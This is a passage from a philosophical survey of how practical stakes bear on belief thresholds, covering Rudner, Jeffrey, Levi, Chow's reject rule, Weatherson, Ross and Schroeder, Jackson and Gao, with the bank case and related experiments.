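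Dorst acknowledges that this flexibility might seem to make the theory empty. Someone who believes that it will rain and snow, but not that it will snow, could claim to have a higher threshold for snow alone. He replies that thresholds must come from the values of true and false beliefs, which depend on the priorities of the conversation and must satisfy formal constraints. This reply is fair in principle, but in the lottery case he chooses −0.923 because it produces the answer that people give, so the example illustrates the theory without testing it.

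The practical harm from an error is easier to check than the badness of a false belief in itself. A hospital can estimate how much money an allergic reaction costs or how many days of illness it causes, but it is hard to see what anyone could measure to find out whether a false belief is twice or 20 times as bad as a true one is good.

### Rudner, Jeffrey and Levi

Philosophers of science debated which values belong in such a rule long before anyone asked the question about AI systems. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. No hypothesis is completely verified, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argues that this is an ethical decision because it depends on how serious a mistake would be.

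Richard Rudner compares a drug that may contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that may be defective. We would want much more confidence that the drug is safe than that the buckles are sound. He also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever considered the question in that form.

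Jeffrey rejects the premise that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses. His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A physician might use the vaccine on a child, and a vet might use it on a pet monkey. The probability is the same in both cases, but a mistake would be much worse in the child's. If the scientist simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis, that single verdict can't suit both uses, and the physician's stricter threshold would be wrong for the vet. Jeffrey concludes that the scientist should report the probability and leave the decision to the people who know what the vaccine is for.

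His proposal fits the assistant well. A report of "93%" tells each user that relying on the claim is worthwhile if an error would cost less than 0.93/0.07, or about 13, times what being right would gain. The quiz writer can go ahead and the allergic user can read the label, without the assistant having to know which is which. (They do have to know what to do with a probability.)

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that determining that a hypothesis has probability p means accepting another hypothesis, that its probability is p. Jeffrey answers that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either. This seems right about having a credence, since someone can be 93% confident of rain without holding any opinion about her own confidence. It is less convincing about reporting a credence, because whoever writes "93%" on a form has decided to stop investigating and to write that number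 rather than another, and a mistake about the number could also do harm.

Jeffrey counts Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also concedes that the view looks nothing like science as we know it, since textbooks print Maxwell's equations as laws, without probabilities. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results.

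Isaac Levi accepted Rudner's premise but rejected his conclusion. In *Must the scientist make value judgements?*, first published in 1960, he argued that scientists can and should accept hypotheses without letting their personal values affect the choice. His 1962 paper *On the seriousness of mistakes* separates deciding what to believe from deciding how to act.

Levi holds that inquiry has its own values. An investigator who wants the truth can be more or less cautious about accepting a hypothesis, and can suspend judgment when the evidence is poor, without considering who will use the result. The toxicologist can therefore believe that the drug is safe while the manufacturer orders more tests out of concern for its customers.

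Rudner puts practical values into the formula and Levi puts in the values of inquiry, while Jeffrey would have the scientist supply only p and leave the rest to other people. Levi's theory isn't the Lockean thesis. Dorst points out that it also requires beliefs to be closed under deduction, which doesn't follow from accuracy alone.

### Chow's rule for classifiers

In 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow published an analysis of the same choice for machines that recognise patterns. A classifier that has to name a category for every input will sometimes guess badly, so Chow allowed it to reject an input instead. His rule rejects an input when the probability of the most likely category falls below a threshold set by the costs of an error, a rejection and a correct classification.

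Suppose a post office uses a machine to read handwritten digits on envelopes. A correct reading costs nothing extra, passing the envelope to a clerk costs 6 pence, and sending a letter to the wrong town costs 60 pence. Treating the costs as negative values, the threshold is (−6 + 60)/(0 + 60), or 0.9. The machine should accept a reading of "7" if its confidence is 0.93, but pass the envelope to the clerk if its confidence is 0.88.

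Chow showed that, if the probabilities are correct, no other rule gives fewer errors for the same rate of rejection. Raising the threshold reduces both errors and coverage, the share of inputs that the machine classifies. The post office can use 0.9 for every envelope as long as the costs stay the same. If a lost passport costs £60 instead of 60 pence, the threshold for envelopes containing passports is 0.999.

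The machine's probabilities and the post office's costs are enough to determine what it should do, so there is no need to ask whether it believes that the digit is a 7.

### From committing to believing

The derivation so far shows when committing has a higher expected value than holding back. Drawing a conclusion about belief from it requires a further premise, which depends on the kind of value in the formula.

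Deriving a threshold from accuracy values requires a premise that connects accuracy with rationality. The argument Rooyakkers sets out has three premises: accuracy is the only thing that makes all-or-nothing beliefs valuable in themselves, the scoring assumptions are correct, and a rational agent's beliefs maximise expected accuracy. Together with the theorem, these imply that people should believe what they are sufficiently confident of. Anyone who agrees with Nelkin that statistics alone never justify a belief can accept the theorem and reject one of the premises.

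The usual defence of the requirement that credences obey the laws of probability faces a problem if beliefs and credences are separate attitudes. *How inaccurate is your total doxastic state?* describes someone with a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation, which add up to more than 1. If only her credences count, she would be more accurate with 0.55 and 0.45, whether or not the claim is true. But suppose she also scores 0.4 for a true belief and −0.6 for a false one, so that her threshold for belief is 0.6. At 0.55 she would no longer believe the claim, so she would miss the 0.4 if it is true. No alternative that respects the threshold is then sure to be more accurate overall.

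Dorst's answer is to improve the credences first, while holding the beliefs fixed, and then ask which beliefs the improved credences support. The post also considers the answer that a belief is nothing more than the credence, so it gets no separate score.

Dorst bases that denial on what he calls the Pragmatist Premise, the claim that the main reason for attributing mental attitudes to people is to explain, predict and make sense of what they do. He imagines a philosopher who claims to have discovered "thredence", an attitude that people have towards any claim in which their credence is at least 0.3 and below 0.4. Thredence explains nothing that credence doesn't already explain, so there is no reason to think it is an attitude in its own right. Dorst argues that if a rational person's beliefs can likewise be read off her credences and the priorities of the context, belief isn't a separate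 attitude either. A critic who thinks belief simplifies reasoning in ways that credence can't will reject the comparison.

To derive a belief threshold from practical costs, we must also assume that the threshold for acting on a claim is the threshold for believing it. Theories that identify belief with readiness to act supply one version of this assumption. Without some such assumption, the allergic user's λ of 49 implies that the assistant shouldn't answer, but doesn't determine what the assistant believes.

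The premise also has to limit which practical values count. Suppose someone offers 1,000 points to anyone who believes that the cough medicine contains no aspirin, whether or not it does. At λ = 49, a true belief is now worth 1,001, a false one 951 and no belief 0, so the formula gives a threshold of −951/50. Any credence exceeds a negative threshold, even that of a person who has just read "aspirin" on the label. The offer gives her a reason to say that the medicine contains no aspirin, but it doesn't make the belief reasonable.

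## Theories on which stakes decide what is believed

Several theories supply the missing premise by tying belief to action. If believing that the bank will be open means being ready to act as if it will be, the threshold for acting is also the threshold for believing, and it rises with how bad an error would be. The theories differ on whether the stakes affect what Hannah believes or only what she can rationally believe, and on whether believing is just being confident enough.

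### Weatherson's test

In *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?*, Weatherson (2005) starts from the idea that to believe something is to treat it as true when deciding what to do. Someone who already treats a claim as true would not change her preferences on supposing that it is true. So on his test, she believes the claim if supposing it true would leave her preferences the same for every choice that matters.

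Suppose Hannah's credence that the bank will be open on Saturday is 0.95. She loses 5 by queueing today and nothing by coming back on Saturday if the bank is open. If it is closed, she loses 10 in the low-stakes case and 1,000 in the high-stakes case. By the formula for committing or holding back, the threshold for coming back is 5/10, or 0.5, in the low-stakes case and 995/1,000, or 0.995, in the high-stakes case.

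| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of queueing today | 5 | 5 |
| Expected cost of coming back | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 | 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 |
| What she prefers | Coming back | Queueing |
| What she prefers, supposing the bank will be open | Coming back | Coming back |
| Does she believe it will be open? | Yes | No |

Neither threshold is arbitrary, because each is the point at which Hannah's preference switches from queueing to coming back.

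Under the full test, a person believes p if and only if, for all options A and B and every proposition q, conditioning on p as well as q never changes whether she thinks A is at least as good as B.

The extra proposition q makes the test stricter than comparing credence with 0.5 or 0.995. Suppose that Hannah, in the low-stakes case, takes seriously the possibility that the bank has just changed its hours, and that her credence that it will be open would be only 0.3 if it had. Given a change of hours, coming back has an expected cost of 7, so she prefers to queue, but given both a change of hours and an open bank, she prefers to come back. Because these preferences differ, she fails the test, even though her overall credence is still 0.95. Belief on Weatherson's theory therefore requires some of the resilience to new information that Leitgeb's stability theory demands.

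If A and B could be any options, hardly anyone would count as believing anything. Weatherson imagines a bet that costs him a penny if a statue fails to wave back at him, and wins him eternal life in paradise if random quantum effects make it wave. He would take the bet, but not on the supposition that the statue will stay still, so by the unrestricted test he doesn't believe it will stay still. He therefore counts only options that are live, meaning that the person could actually take them, and salient, meaning that she takes them seriously in deciding. The statue bet isn't live, because nobody has offered it to him. Gambling thousands of dollars by phone is a live option for him but not a salient one, and playing for the Boston Red Sox may be salient to a daydreamer without being live.

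The test also gives the right result when someone is offered 1,000 points for believing that the cough medicine contains no aspirin. An allergic woman who has just read "aspirin" on the label may want the points, but she prefers not to take the medicine. Supposing that it contains no aspirin would reverse that preference, so by this test she doesn't believe the claim, however large the reward.

### Belief or rational belief?

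Weatherson thinks his theory shows something about the mind and nothing special about justification. He considers the view that two people with the same evidence are always justified in believing the same things, and derives it from three assumptions:

- The same evidence justifies the same degree of confidence.
- A person is justified in believing a claim if she is justified in having a degree of confidence that is enough, in her situation, for believing it.
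- Two people with the same degree of confidence in a claim either both believe it or both don't.

He accepts the first two assumptions and rejects the last. On his account, if Hannah is 95% confident in the high-stakes case and prefers to queue, she doesn't believe the bank will be open, so she has no unjustified belief that it will. If she drives home because she is 99.9% confident, she does believe it, and her mistake is being more confident than one memory of a Saturday visit warrants.

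Ganson, in *Great Expectations*, also defends a theory of belief itself, but gives confidence a smaller role. In 2008 she proposed that a person who believes a claim must be confident enough of it to be willing to act as if it were true in her circumstances. Ross and Schroeder read this as pragmatic credal reductivism, the view that belief consists only in such confidence. Ganson replies that she meant it as a necessary condition. She adds that the condition concerns whether the person is willing to act, not whether acting would be rational. On her view, a worrier who refuses to rely on a claim does not believe it, even if her confidence makes relying on it rational, while a reckless man who relies on a claim when he shouldn't may believe it.

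Ganson holds that belief also requires a range of dispositions to reason, act and feel. Someone who believes the ice is dangerously thin skates warily, warns other people and shudders at the thought of falling in. Enough confidence makes these reactions possible but doesn't guarantee them.

One of her examples shows why confidence might not be enough. Sherlock knows that one of 10,000 equally likely suspects on a cruise ship is a murderer, so his credence that the chef is innocent is 0.9999. He can't send the chef home on that basis, since the same reasoning would clear everyone. He then finds bloodstained plumbing tools in a chamber that hardly anyone but a plumber could enter. His credence that Joe the plumber did it rises to 0.999. The remaining suspects are the chef and 9,998 lawyers. Getting into the chamber would have been very hard for the chef but far harder for any of the lawyers,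 so Sherlock's credence in the chef's innocence falls to 0.9991. Now he believes that the chef is innocent and lets him go. A threshold that depends only on the stakes can't explain why he gained this belief, because his credence in it fell while the stakes stayed the same.

Fantl and McGrath's view of belief is harder to classify. Ross and Schroeder quote a passage from Fantl and McGrath's book *Knowledge in an Uncertain World* in which they say that believing a claim is having enough credence in it for it to be one's motivating reason for everything relevant that one might do. Ganson points to other passages in which Fantl and McGrath treat this only as a necessary condition for belief. Their best-known principles concern justification and knowledge. In 2002 they argued that a person is justified in believing a claim only if it is rational for her to have the preferences she would have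 if the claim were true. They later argued that what a person knows is well enough supported to justify her in acting on it.

Jessica Brown offers a counterexample to this later principle. A surgeon knows that the left kidney is the diseased one, but she checks the records again just before operating because a mistake would be serious. Ganson answers that until she has checked, the surgeon believes only that the left kidney is probably the diseased one, and so doesn't know that it is. This saves the principle, but it is hard to accept, because a minute earlier the surgeon would have told a colleague "it's the left one" without hesitating. Ganson also allows that the surgeon might be an in-between case, with some but not all of a believer's dispositions.

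On Dustin Locke's decision-theoretic Lockean thesis ("Lockean" refers to John Locke), believing a claim is rational exactly when it is rational to be confident enough in it to justify certain kinds of practical reasoning. If planning the weekend around an open bank is reasoning of this kind, a credence of 0.95 makes the belief rational in the low-stakes case but not in the high-stakes case. The thesis is only about rational belief and leaves open whether belief itself consists in confidence above some threshold. Unlike Weatherson, Locke can therefore say that in the high-stakes case Hannah still believes the bank will be open, but is irrational to do so.

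Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, hold that practical considerations can or should shift a kind of threshold for belief, but deny that these considerations affect whether the belief is justified (purism about justification). Their view allows the same evidence to permit more than one attitude. Ganson describes such a situation from her own life, when a radiologist told her "this looks like cancer" before the biopsy results arrived. She thinks it would have been reasonable either to believe that it was cancer or to believe only that it was likely. A theory with one threshold for each situation has trouble allowing both attitudes, because her credence and the stakes were the same either way.

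All these theories also have to deal with people who are mistaken about the stakes. In Weatherson (2024), in *Rationality*, Coraline has read in a reliable book that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415. Someone offers her a bet that pays $1 if the book is right and costs her the number of dollars written on a slip of paper if it is wrong. The number is a billion. Coraline saw it a few minutes ago but is somehow convinced it is ten, so she takes the bet. Weatherson holds that she believes the date, because belief depends on the stakes as the believer sees them, and that this belief is rational, because her irrational belief is the one about the slip. But he holds that she doesn't know the date, because knowledge depends on the actual stakes and the bet she faces is too risky.

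### Beliefs that come and go

Ross and Schroeder object that a fully rational person doesn't gain or lose a belief just because her preferences change, unless the change is evidence about the claim. Suppose Stella is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam, but wouldn't bet her life on it to win a penny. If being offered that bet raises the threshold above her credence, the offer makes her stop believing that steel is stronger, which is hard to accept.

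Another of their examples shows that the ratio that sets the threshold can be extreme even when the stakes are tiny. Sarah is dining alone, has no allergies and thinks that the sandwich on the right is almond butter. She likes almond butter a little better than tuna, and tuna better than peanut butter by the same amount, so the three can be scored at 1, 0 and −1. If she takes the tuna when she isn't confident enough about the right-hand sandwich, her threshold is 1/2. If her taste for almond butter then fades until she likes it only 0.01 better than tuna, the threshold rises to 1/1.01, or about 0.99. At a credence of 0.95, she loses her belief about which sandwich is which because she no longer cares much about almond butter.

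Schroeder develops the objection with the case of Sam, who is riding a Ferris wheel and is 98% confident that her seatbelt would hold if she leaned out. At the bottom, where she could fall only four feet, she believes that it would, but at the top she doesn't. If her beliefs affected which bets she accepted independently of her credences, she could accept a pair of bets that guaranteed a loss. At the top, she would pay 2 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the belt wouldn't hold, and at the bottom, she would pay 99 cents for one that pays $1 if it would. Together, the bets would cost her $1.01 and pay exactly $1.

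Schroeder points out that pragmatic credal reductivists avoid this loss because they hold that credences alone determine which bets are rational. Sam's credence stays at 0.98, so she would refuse to pay 99 cents. But they still face a problem, because at the bottom Sam believes that the belt would hold and can foresee that she will rationally stop believing it at the top. She can therefore expect to give up a belief she considers true without having learned anything.

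In his later work, Weatherson accepts that rational people will drop a belief when being wrong would be too harmful, and also when checking is easy enough. He describes a kind of vigilance, an automatic disposition to replace "it's true" with "it's very probably true" in such situations. It has to be automatic because someone who stops to ask whether she should doubt a claim is already doubting it. This helps explain the change in Stella and Sam, but it doesn't show that they lose a belief. They could just as well keep the belief and stop relying on it for a while, which is how Ross and Schroeder understand these cases.

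Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, replies separately to critics who find it absurd that a person could gain knowledge by becoming indifferent to the consequences. He argues that their objections, if they worked, would refute any theory that distinguishes knowledge from rational true belief. That may be a fair defence of stake-sensitive knowledge, but it helps a theory of belief less, because Sam's complaint is that her own opinion keeps changing.

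Schroeder keeps pragmatic encroachment but removes the instability. He compares beliefs to long-term policies, so the relevant stakes are those over the whole period in which a person expects to hold the belief. Someone who wonders whether he has a penicillin allergy faces high stakes every time he needs an antibiotic, and he can easily take an alternative. He can reasonably want more evidence than usual before believing that he has no allergy, even after he leaves the hospital. Hannah's mortgage deadline raises the stakes only for a weekend, so Schroeder accepts that his approach may have to give up the bank case. He argues that cases like the allergy always supported encroachment better.

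### False beliefs and high credences

If Hannah believed that the bank would be open and it was closed, she was wrong. If she was only 95% confident, she can say that she never took a stand and had allowed a 5% chance that it would be closed. Fantl and McGrath use this difference to argue against a fixed threshold. If belief is just a credence above 0.98, someone with a credence of 0.99 in a falsehood must have made a mistake, and it seems that she hasn't. Ross and Schroeder reply that the objection applies equally to a threshold set by the stakes. If the threshold for Hannah's low-stakes choice is 0.5, her credence of 0.95 counts as belief, but she can still defend herself in the same way.

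Weatherson now agrees that belief is more than high credence. He imagines a scientist, Marie, who knows that an event has a 0.999 chance of happening and tells her assistant that it will probably happen. The event doesn't happen, but her answer was exactly right. A defender of thresholds could reply that Marie would have been wrong if she had said an unhedged "yes" instead of "probably". But that reply distinguishes two things she might say, and the theory needs a difference between two states of mind.

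In *Knowledge* (2024), Weatherson explains that his earlier theory focused on the outputs of deliberation when it should have focused on the inputs. His new account has two conditions, which he thinks may be jointly sufficient for belief. The person must take the claim for granted in some possible decision, and she must give the same answer, for the same reasons, to every question that interests her, whether or not she supposes the claim to be true. Because the reasons must match too, someone like Renzo can pass the old test and fail the new one. He picks the train he would have picked if he had taken it for granted that the scanner would accept his ticket, but his calculation allows for a rejection.

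On Weatherson's new account, no credence is high enough to guarantee belief. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it has landed heads twice, even if that takes infinitely many tosses. Following Timothy Williamson, Weatherson argues that the probability of heads on at least one toss is 1, and so is the probability of heads on at least one toss after the first. Betting on heads on at least one toss is still better than betting on heads after the first toss, since it can't do worse and could do better. Anyone who took for granted that a later toss would land heads would be indifferent between the bets. So a rational person can assign probability 1 to heads on a later toss without believing that it will happen. Weatherson's theory still makes belief depend on a person's interests, but it no longer contains a threshold.

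### Claims that make no difference

Weatherson noticed early on that his test fails for claims that have no bearing on any choice. For example, he thinks that Julius Caesar had breakfast on the morning he crossed the Rubicon. Weatherson's preferences stay the same whether he supposes that Caesar ate breakfast or that Caesar didn't, so the test implies that he believes both claims.

His remedy is to count believing or not believing a claim among the options. A person prefers to believe a claim if her credence in it is above one-half and it passes the original test. Supposing the claim is true must then also leave her preferences about what to believe unchanged. This rules out the belief that Caesar skipped breakfast.

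Ross and Schroeder argue that one-half is far too low a threshold for belief. They cite 0.5005 as the chance that an American penny lands heads. Suppose Flip knows this figure, and nothing he cares about depends on the next toss of such a penny by a Lithuanian xylophonist. By Weatherson's rule, Flip must believe that the penny will land heads, but surely he can lack an opinion about it.

They also describe Gala, who has a credence of 2/3 in each of three claims about Salvador Dalí's moustache: that the number of hairs in the left half isn't divisible by three, that the number in the right half isn't, and that at least one of the numbers is. The claims can't all be true, but she believes all three if she has no use for them and isn't thinking about them together. Once she considers them together, she believes none of them, because supposing that one is true lowers her credence in each of the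 others from 2/3 to 1/2, which changes what she would prefer to believe. Weatherson accepts that a person can have inconsistent beliefs when she isn't using or considering them all together. He has no comparable answer for Flip in his 2005 theory, where indifference leaves the threshold for belief barely above 1/2.

Most of what people believe about history, geography and their neighbours affects nothing they are deciding now. This is awkward for any theory that derives the threshold from what is at stake in a present choice. A defender could count every choice someone might conceivably face, but those choices include absurd bets like the one on the statue. They are also the same whether or not Hannah has a mortgage, so, as Ross and Schroeder point out, the theory could no longer explain the bank case.

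### Two choices at once

Suppose that Hannah, in the high-stakes case, is also deciding where to change a jar of coins on Saturday. Taking it to the bank costs nothing if the bank is open and 10 if it is closed, while a shop across town costs 5 either way. Her credence that the bank will be open is 0.95, which is above the threshold for the coins (0.5) but below the threshold for the deposit (0.995). She should therefore queue today to deposit the paycheck and plan to take the coins to the bank on Saturday.

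Weatherson's test covers all her live and salient options, so the deposit is enough to make her fail it, and she doesn't believe that the bank will be open. His later account has the same result because it covers every question that interests her. Yet she has just made a sensible plan to go there. If someone asks why she is taking the coins to the bank, "because it'll be open" no longer accurately describes what she believes, though it would have if the deposit hadn't come up.

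One could instead say that she believes it for the coins but not for the deposit. This preserves the natural explanation of each choice. But the question "Does Hannah believe that the bank will be open?" then has no answer until someone specifies a choice, and she can't carry the belief from one piece of planning into the next.

The assistant that is 93% confident about the cough medicine faces this problem constantly, because it can talk to the quiz writer and the allergic user at the same time. If the choices in all its conversations together determine what it believes, one allergic user stops it from believing what it tells the quiz writer. If each conversation is considered separately, the same system both believes and doesn't believe the claim.

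### Lotteries and long books

Varying the threshold with the stakes doesn't by itself solve the lottery paradox. Weatherson's test handles it better because it takes into account how claims bear on one another. If supposing p changes none of a person's preferences, whatever else she supposes, and the same is true of q, then supposing both changes none of them either. Weatherson proves that a person with coherent credences who believes p and believes q also believes "p and q", as long as she is considering all three.

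Wheeler's lottery ticket, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $990, shows how this works. An owner who is wondering whether to throw the ticket away prefers to keep it. If she supposes that it will lose, she is indifferent. So she doesn't believe that it will lose, which fits the reluctance most people feel. Someone who owns no ticket and is thinking only about number 591 does believe that it will lose. If she starts thinking about all 1,000 tickets, she stops believing this. Given that tickets 4 to 1,000 will lose, her credence that ticket 1 will lose is 2/3. Given that ticket 2 will lose as well, that credence drops to 1/2, and she no longer prefers to believe that ticket 1 will lose. So by the test, she doesn't believe that ticket 2 will lose, and the same reasoning applies to every other ticket.

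Weatherson needs a different reply to the preface paradox, because he has to deny that the author rationally believes every claim in her book while expecting some to be false. He compares her to a detective who says "If I had to guess" and then lays out a theory of the crime without further hedging. The detective doesn't believe every detail, and would still investigate other suspects. Weatherson suggests that scholars write the same way. He notes that travel guide writers seem to be held to a stricter standard and seldom write modest prefaces. He also doubts that most authors have all their claims in mind at once, which the paradox requires.

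Christensen and Foley object that people need the simple categories of believing, disbelieving and suspending judgment. Weatherson answers that adding "probably true" and "probably false" makes five categories, which is hardly more work. That seems right, and an AI system could easily apply the same labels to a report with 100 claims. But on his view, many confident statements in books don't express beliefs, and beliefs can disappear when someone considers them together, even if the stakes never change.

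### Experiments on people's judgments

The bank case is supposed to show how people ordinarily judge knowledge and belief. David Rose and colleagues tested this in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (2019) by giving versions of the case to people in many countries. They found little sign that raising the stakes made people less willing to say that the person in the story knew the bank would be open. If the bank case depends on a widely shared intuition, this result removes much of its support.

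In *Knowledge, Experiments and Practical Interests*, Ángel Pinillos (2012) had participants read about Peter, a student who wants his two-page paper to be free of typos. In one version, the paper is a rough draft and a few typos won't matter. In the other, Peter could lose his scholarship over a single typo. Participants then said how many times Peter has to proofread the paper before he knows that there are no typos. The median answer was two in the low-stakes group and five in the high-stakes group. Defenders of encroachment take this as evidence that knowing requires more evidence when more is at stake.

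However, the question contains the words "has to", so people may have been answering how often Peter ought to check. Wesley Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer (2015) tested this in *Knowledge, Stakes, and Mistakes* by replacing "knows" with other verbs. The answers still rose with the stakes when the verb was "believes", which on its own would support Weatherson's view. But they also rose when the verb was "guesses" or "hopes", and it is implausible that hoping has a threshold that depends on the stakes. The proofreading results are therefore weak evidence about knowledge or belief, and the simpler explanation is that people think Peter should be more careful when more depends on his paper.

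These studies measure what people say about someone else's state of mind. Schroeder uses the psychologist Arie Kruglanski's work on "seizing and freezing" to discuss how people form their own beliefs. People who form a belief in a situation that encourages it tend to keep it when they move to a situation in which others don't form it. If that is typical, a person who decides on a quiet afternoon that the bank opens on Saturdays will probably still believe it when she remembers the mortgage, even if she then joins the queue.

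## Theories on which stakes change something other than the threshold

If Hannah can join the queue while still believing that the bank will be open tomorrow, the threat of losing her house must affect something other than the confidence she needs for belief. Philosophers have variously argued that it affects how she reasons, how confident she is, what practical reasons she has, or how strictly people use the word "believes". Defenders of each view have to explain why driving home seems sensible when no bills are due but reckless when the mortgage is due on Sunday.

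### Belief as a default in reasoning

Ross and Schroeder begin with the limits of human reasoning. When Renzo compares his two trains, he takes for granted that the cheaper one costs $2 and will get him to the shop in time if it stops there. He isn't certain of either, since the fare may have gone up, the train may be late, or someone may rob him on the way. He doesn't have time to consider every such possibility before the shop closes.

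To treat a claim as true, in their sense, is to evaluate one's options as one would when supposing it is true. Renzo can't deliberate every time about whether to take this shortcut. If that deliberation used shortcuts too, he would first have to deliberate about those, and so on without end. If it used none, it would be as unmanageable as the reasoning it was meant to shorten. So people must treat some uncertain claims as true automatically. But always doing so would be dangerous, because the woman with the sandwiches would then give her nephew the one on the right.

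Ross and Schroeder suggest that people are disposed to treat certain claims as true by default, but not when the harm a mistake could do is salient. On their reasoning disposition account, believing a claim consists at least partly in having this default disposition.

In the low-stakes case, Hannah plans on the bank being open. In the high-stakes case, the thought of losing the house overrides this default, and she takes into account the 5% chance that the bank is closed. She still has the disposition to plan on its being open, just as a driver who follows a diversion still has the habit of taking the usual road. If a relative offers to cover the mortgage payment, she returns to the default without having to form the belief again.

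The account still lets stakes affect knowledge. Ross and Schroeder distinguish stored beliefs from occurrent ones, which are active in the person's mind. They assume that someone is justified in occurrently holding an attitude only if it would be rational for her to act as the attitude disposes her to in her situation. When Hannah's house is at risk, it would be irrational for her to treat the claim that the bank will be open as true, so she isn't justified in occurrently believing it. If knowledge requires enough justification for occurrent belief, she doesn't know the claim either, although her stored belief may be rational.

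On this account, belief can't just be credence above some level. Ross and Schroeder imagine Quirin, who treats claims as true when his credence in them is between 0.99 and 0.999999, but treats more probable claims as merely extremely likely. If belief were high credence, he would believe the more probable claims too, even though he doesn't treat them as true. The argument works as long as someone like Quirin is possible, however bizarre he would be.

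The account also explains why it is rational to keep a belief when the stakes rise. Ross and Schroeder think beliefs serve two competing ends, making good decisions and saving mental effort. Dropping a belief on Friday and forming it again on Monday would waste effort, since Hannah can override it for the weekend. The same two ends explain why Flip needn't believe that a penny with a 0.5005 chance of heads will land heads. A habit of taking such claims for granted would usually do more harm than good, and picking out the harmless exceptions would take too much effort.

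These explanations depend on people being unable to reason with all their credences at once. Ross and Schroeder accept this, saying that we wouldn't need outright belief if we had infinite cognitive resources, and that their explanations may not hold for believers very different from us. This matters when the believer might be a computer program. A system that calculated expected values at every step could have a credence of 0.93 in a claim without believing anything, while a system that took shortcuts could have the same credence and believe it. Measuring the credence wouldn't show which kind of system it was.

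### Believing without relying

Jackson (2019), in *Belief and Credence*, agrees that belief and credence are separate attitudes but denies that stakes affect the justification of either. In the low-stakes case, it is rational for Hannah to believe that the bank will be open and to rely on that belief when deciding what to do. In the high-stakes case, it is still rational for her to believe it, even occurrently, but she ought to rely on her credence instead. She then takes into account the possibility that the bank will be closed, which she ignores when she relies on her belief.

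Jackson compares the two attitudes to the brushes used for painting a room. A roller covers the wall quickly. A small brush is better around the door, where mistakes show, but would take far too long for the whole room. In an example adapted from DeRose, someone sees her colleague's coat and backpack in the office and believes that the colleague is in the building. She can rely on this belief if a friend casually asks. But if police investigating a murder want a list of everyone who was there, she ought to consider that the colleague may have left the coat behind.

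Some of the best evidence for this view comes from cases where people seem to believe something they would be foolish to act on. In an example from Baron Reed, Alex is in an experiment on memory and stress. He gets a jellybean for each right answer, a very painful electric shock for each wrong one, and nothing if he stays silent. The experimenter asks when Julius Caesar was born. Alex believes it was in 100 BC, but he isn't certain, so he says nothing. It would be strange to say that he has no view about the date. Similarly, if Hannah's wife asks her why she is queueing when the bank will be open tomorrow, Hannah can naturally reply that she knows it will be, but would rather play it safe.

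Critics of dualism ask why anyone needs beliefs as well as credences. If both lead to the same choice, the belief is superfluous, and if they don't, it seems better to trust the credence. Jackson answers that relying on a belief is quicker and usually accurate enough. A person with only credences would have to compare each one with a threshold before she could ignore the possibility of error, which would take much of the effort that a belief is supposed to save. Choosing between the two attitudes could also take effort, but Jackson thinks people usually switch by instinct.

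It is harder to say what is left of a belief that someone has stopped relying on. Jackson takes a list of dispositions from William Alston. A believer tends to say yes when asked about the claim, to feel that it is so, to believe what she thinks follows from it, and to be surprised if it turns out to be false. Hannah would be surprised to find the bank closed on Saturday, but so would someone who was 95% confident that it would be open and had no further attitude. The list shows that a belief could survive without guiding decisions, but it doesn't help an observer much in finding out whether it has.

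Someone who says "I believe it'll be open, but I'm not risking it" might just be expressing high confidence. Jackson replies that we should take people's reports of their own minds at face value unless we have reason not to. She also holds that people who assert something without qualification are usually relying on that belief, so Hannah may believe that the bank will be open without being in a position to say simply "it'll be open".

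Jackson supports her account with studies in which people with more at stake put in more effort and reason with less bias. The studies fit the idea that high stakes change how people reason, but they don't show that people keep their beliefs when this happens, because someone who had lost the belief would have just as much reason to think harder.

### Stakes that lower credence

Gao argues in *Credal Pragmatism* that higher stakes usually lower people's credence and leave the threshold unchanged. If Hannah's threshold is 0.9 and the thought of foreclosure lowers her credence from 0.95 to 0.81, she stops believing that the bank will be open.

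Gao points out that it sounds odd to say "I'm exactly as confident as before, but I no longer believe it". It is much more natural to say "I'm not as sure as I was". The best evidence, though, comes from a 1987 experiment by the psychologists Mayseless and Kruglanski. Participants had to identify 12 digits that appeared very briefly on a screen. They could view each digit as often as they liked, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after every viewing. The experimenters told one group that forming clear-cut opinions is a sign of intelligence, and promised another group attractive rewards only if they identified all 12 digits correctly. A third group got no special instructions. The averages were:

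| | Told that clear-cut opinions show intelligence | No special instructions | Rewarded only for 12 correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First confidence rating | 50.8 | 34.8 | 27.4 |
| Number of viewings | 3.2 | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| Confidence on reaching an answer | 78.0 | 58.0 | 90.8 |

The first row supports Gao, because people with more to lose by being wrong reported less confidence after the same kind of glimpse. However, people who have just heard that clear-cut opinions show intelligence have a motive to report high confidence even if they don't feel it. The comparison between the other two groups is less affected by this problem, and it shows a difference of only about seven points. Gao acknowledges that self-reports are fallible and that these studies are only partial evidence, but argues that sincere reports of confidence are usually a reasonable guide to it.

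Gao also uses the last row as evidence against a threshold that moves with the stakes. If people in a hurry to form an opinion had a lower threshold, they should have settled on an answer at a lower confidence than the group without instructions, but they settled at a higher one. This argument is weaker, because people may stop at a confidence above their threshold. Among those in a hurry, confidence changed by an average of 38 points from one rating to the next, so someone with a threshold of 60 could go from 51 to 89 in one viewing and stop there. Later experiments by Webster are harder to reconcile with a moving threshold. In one of them, the average final confidence was 5.7 for people inclined to put off a conclusion, 8.4 for a neutral group, and 10.5 for people eager to reach one.

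Higher stakes might both raise the threshold for belief and lower confidence. Gao prefers the simpler theory, on which stakes change only one of the two.

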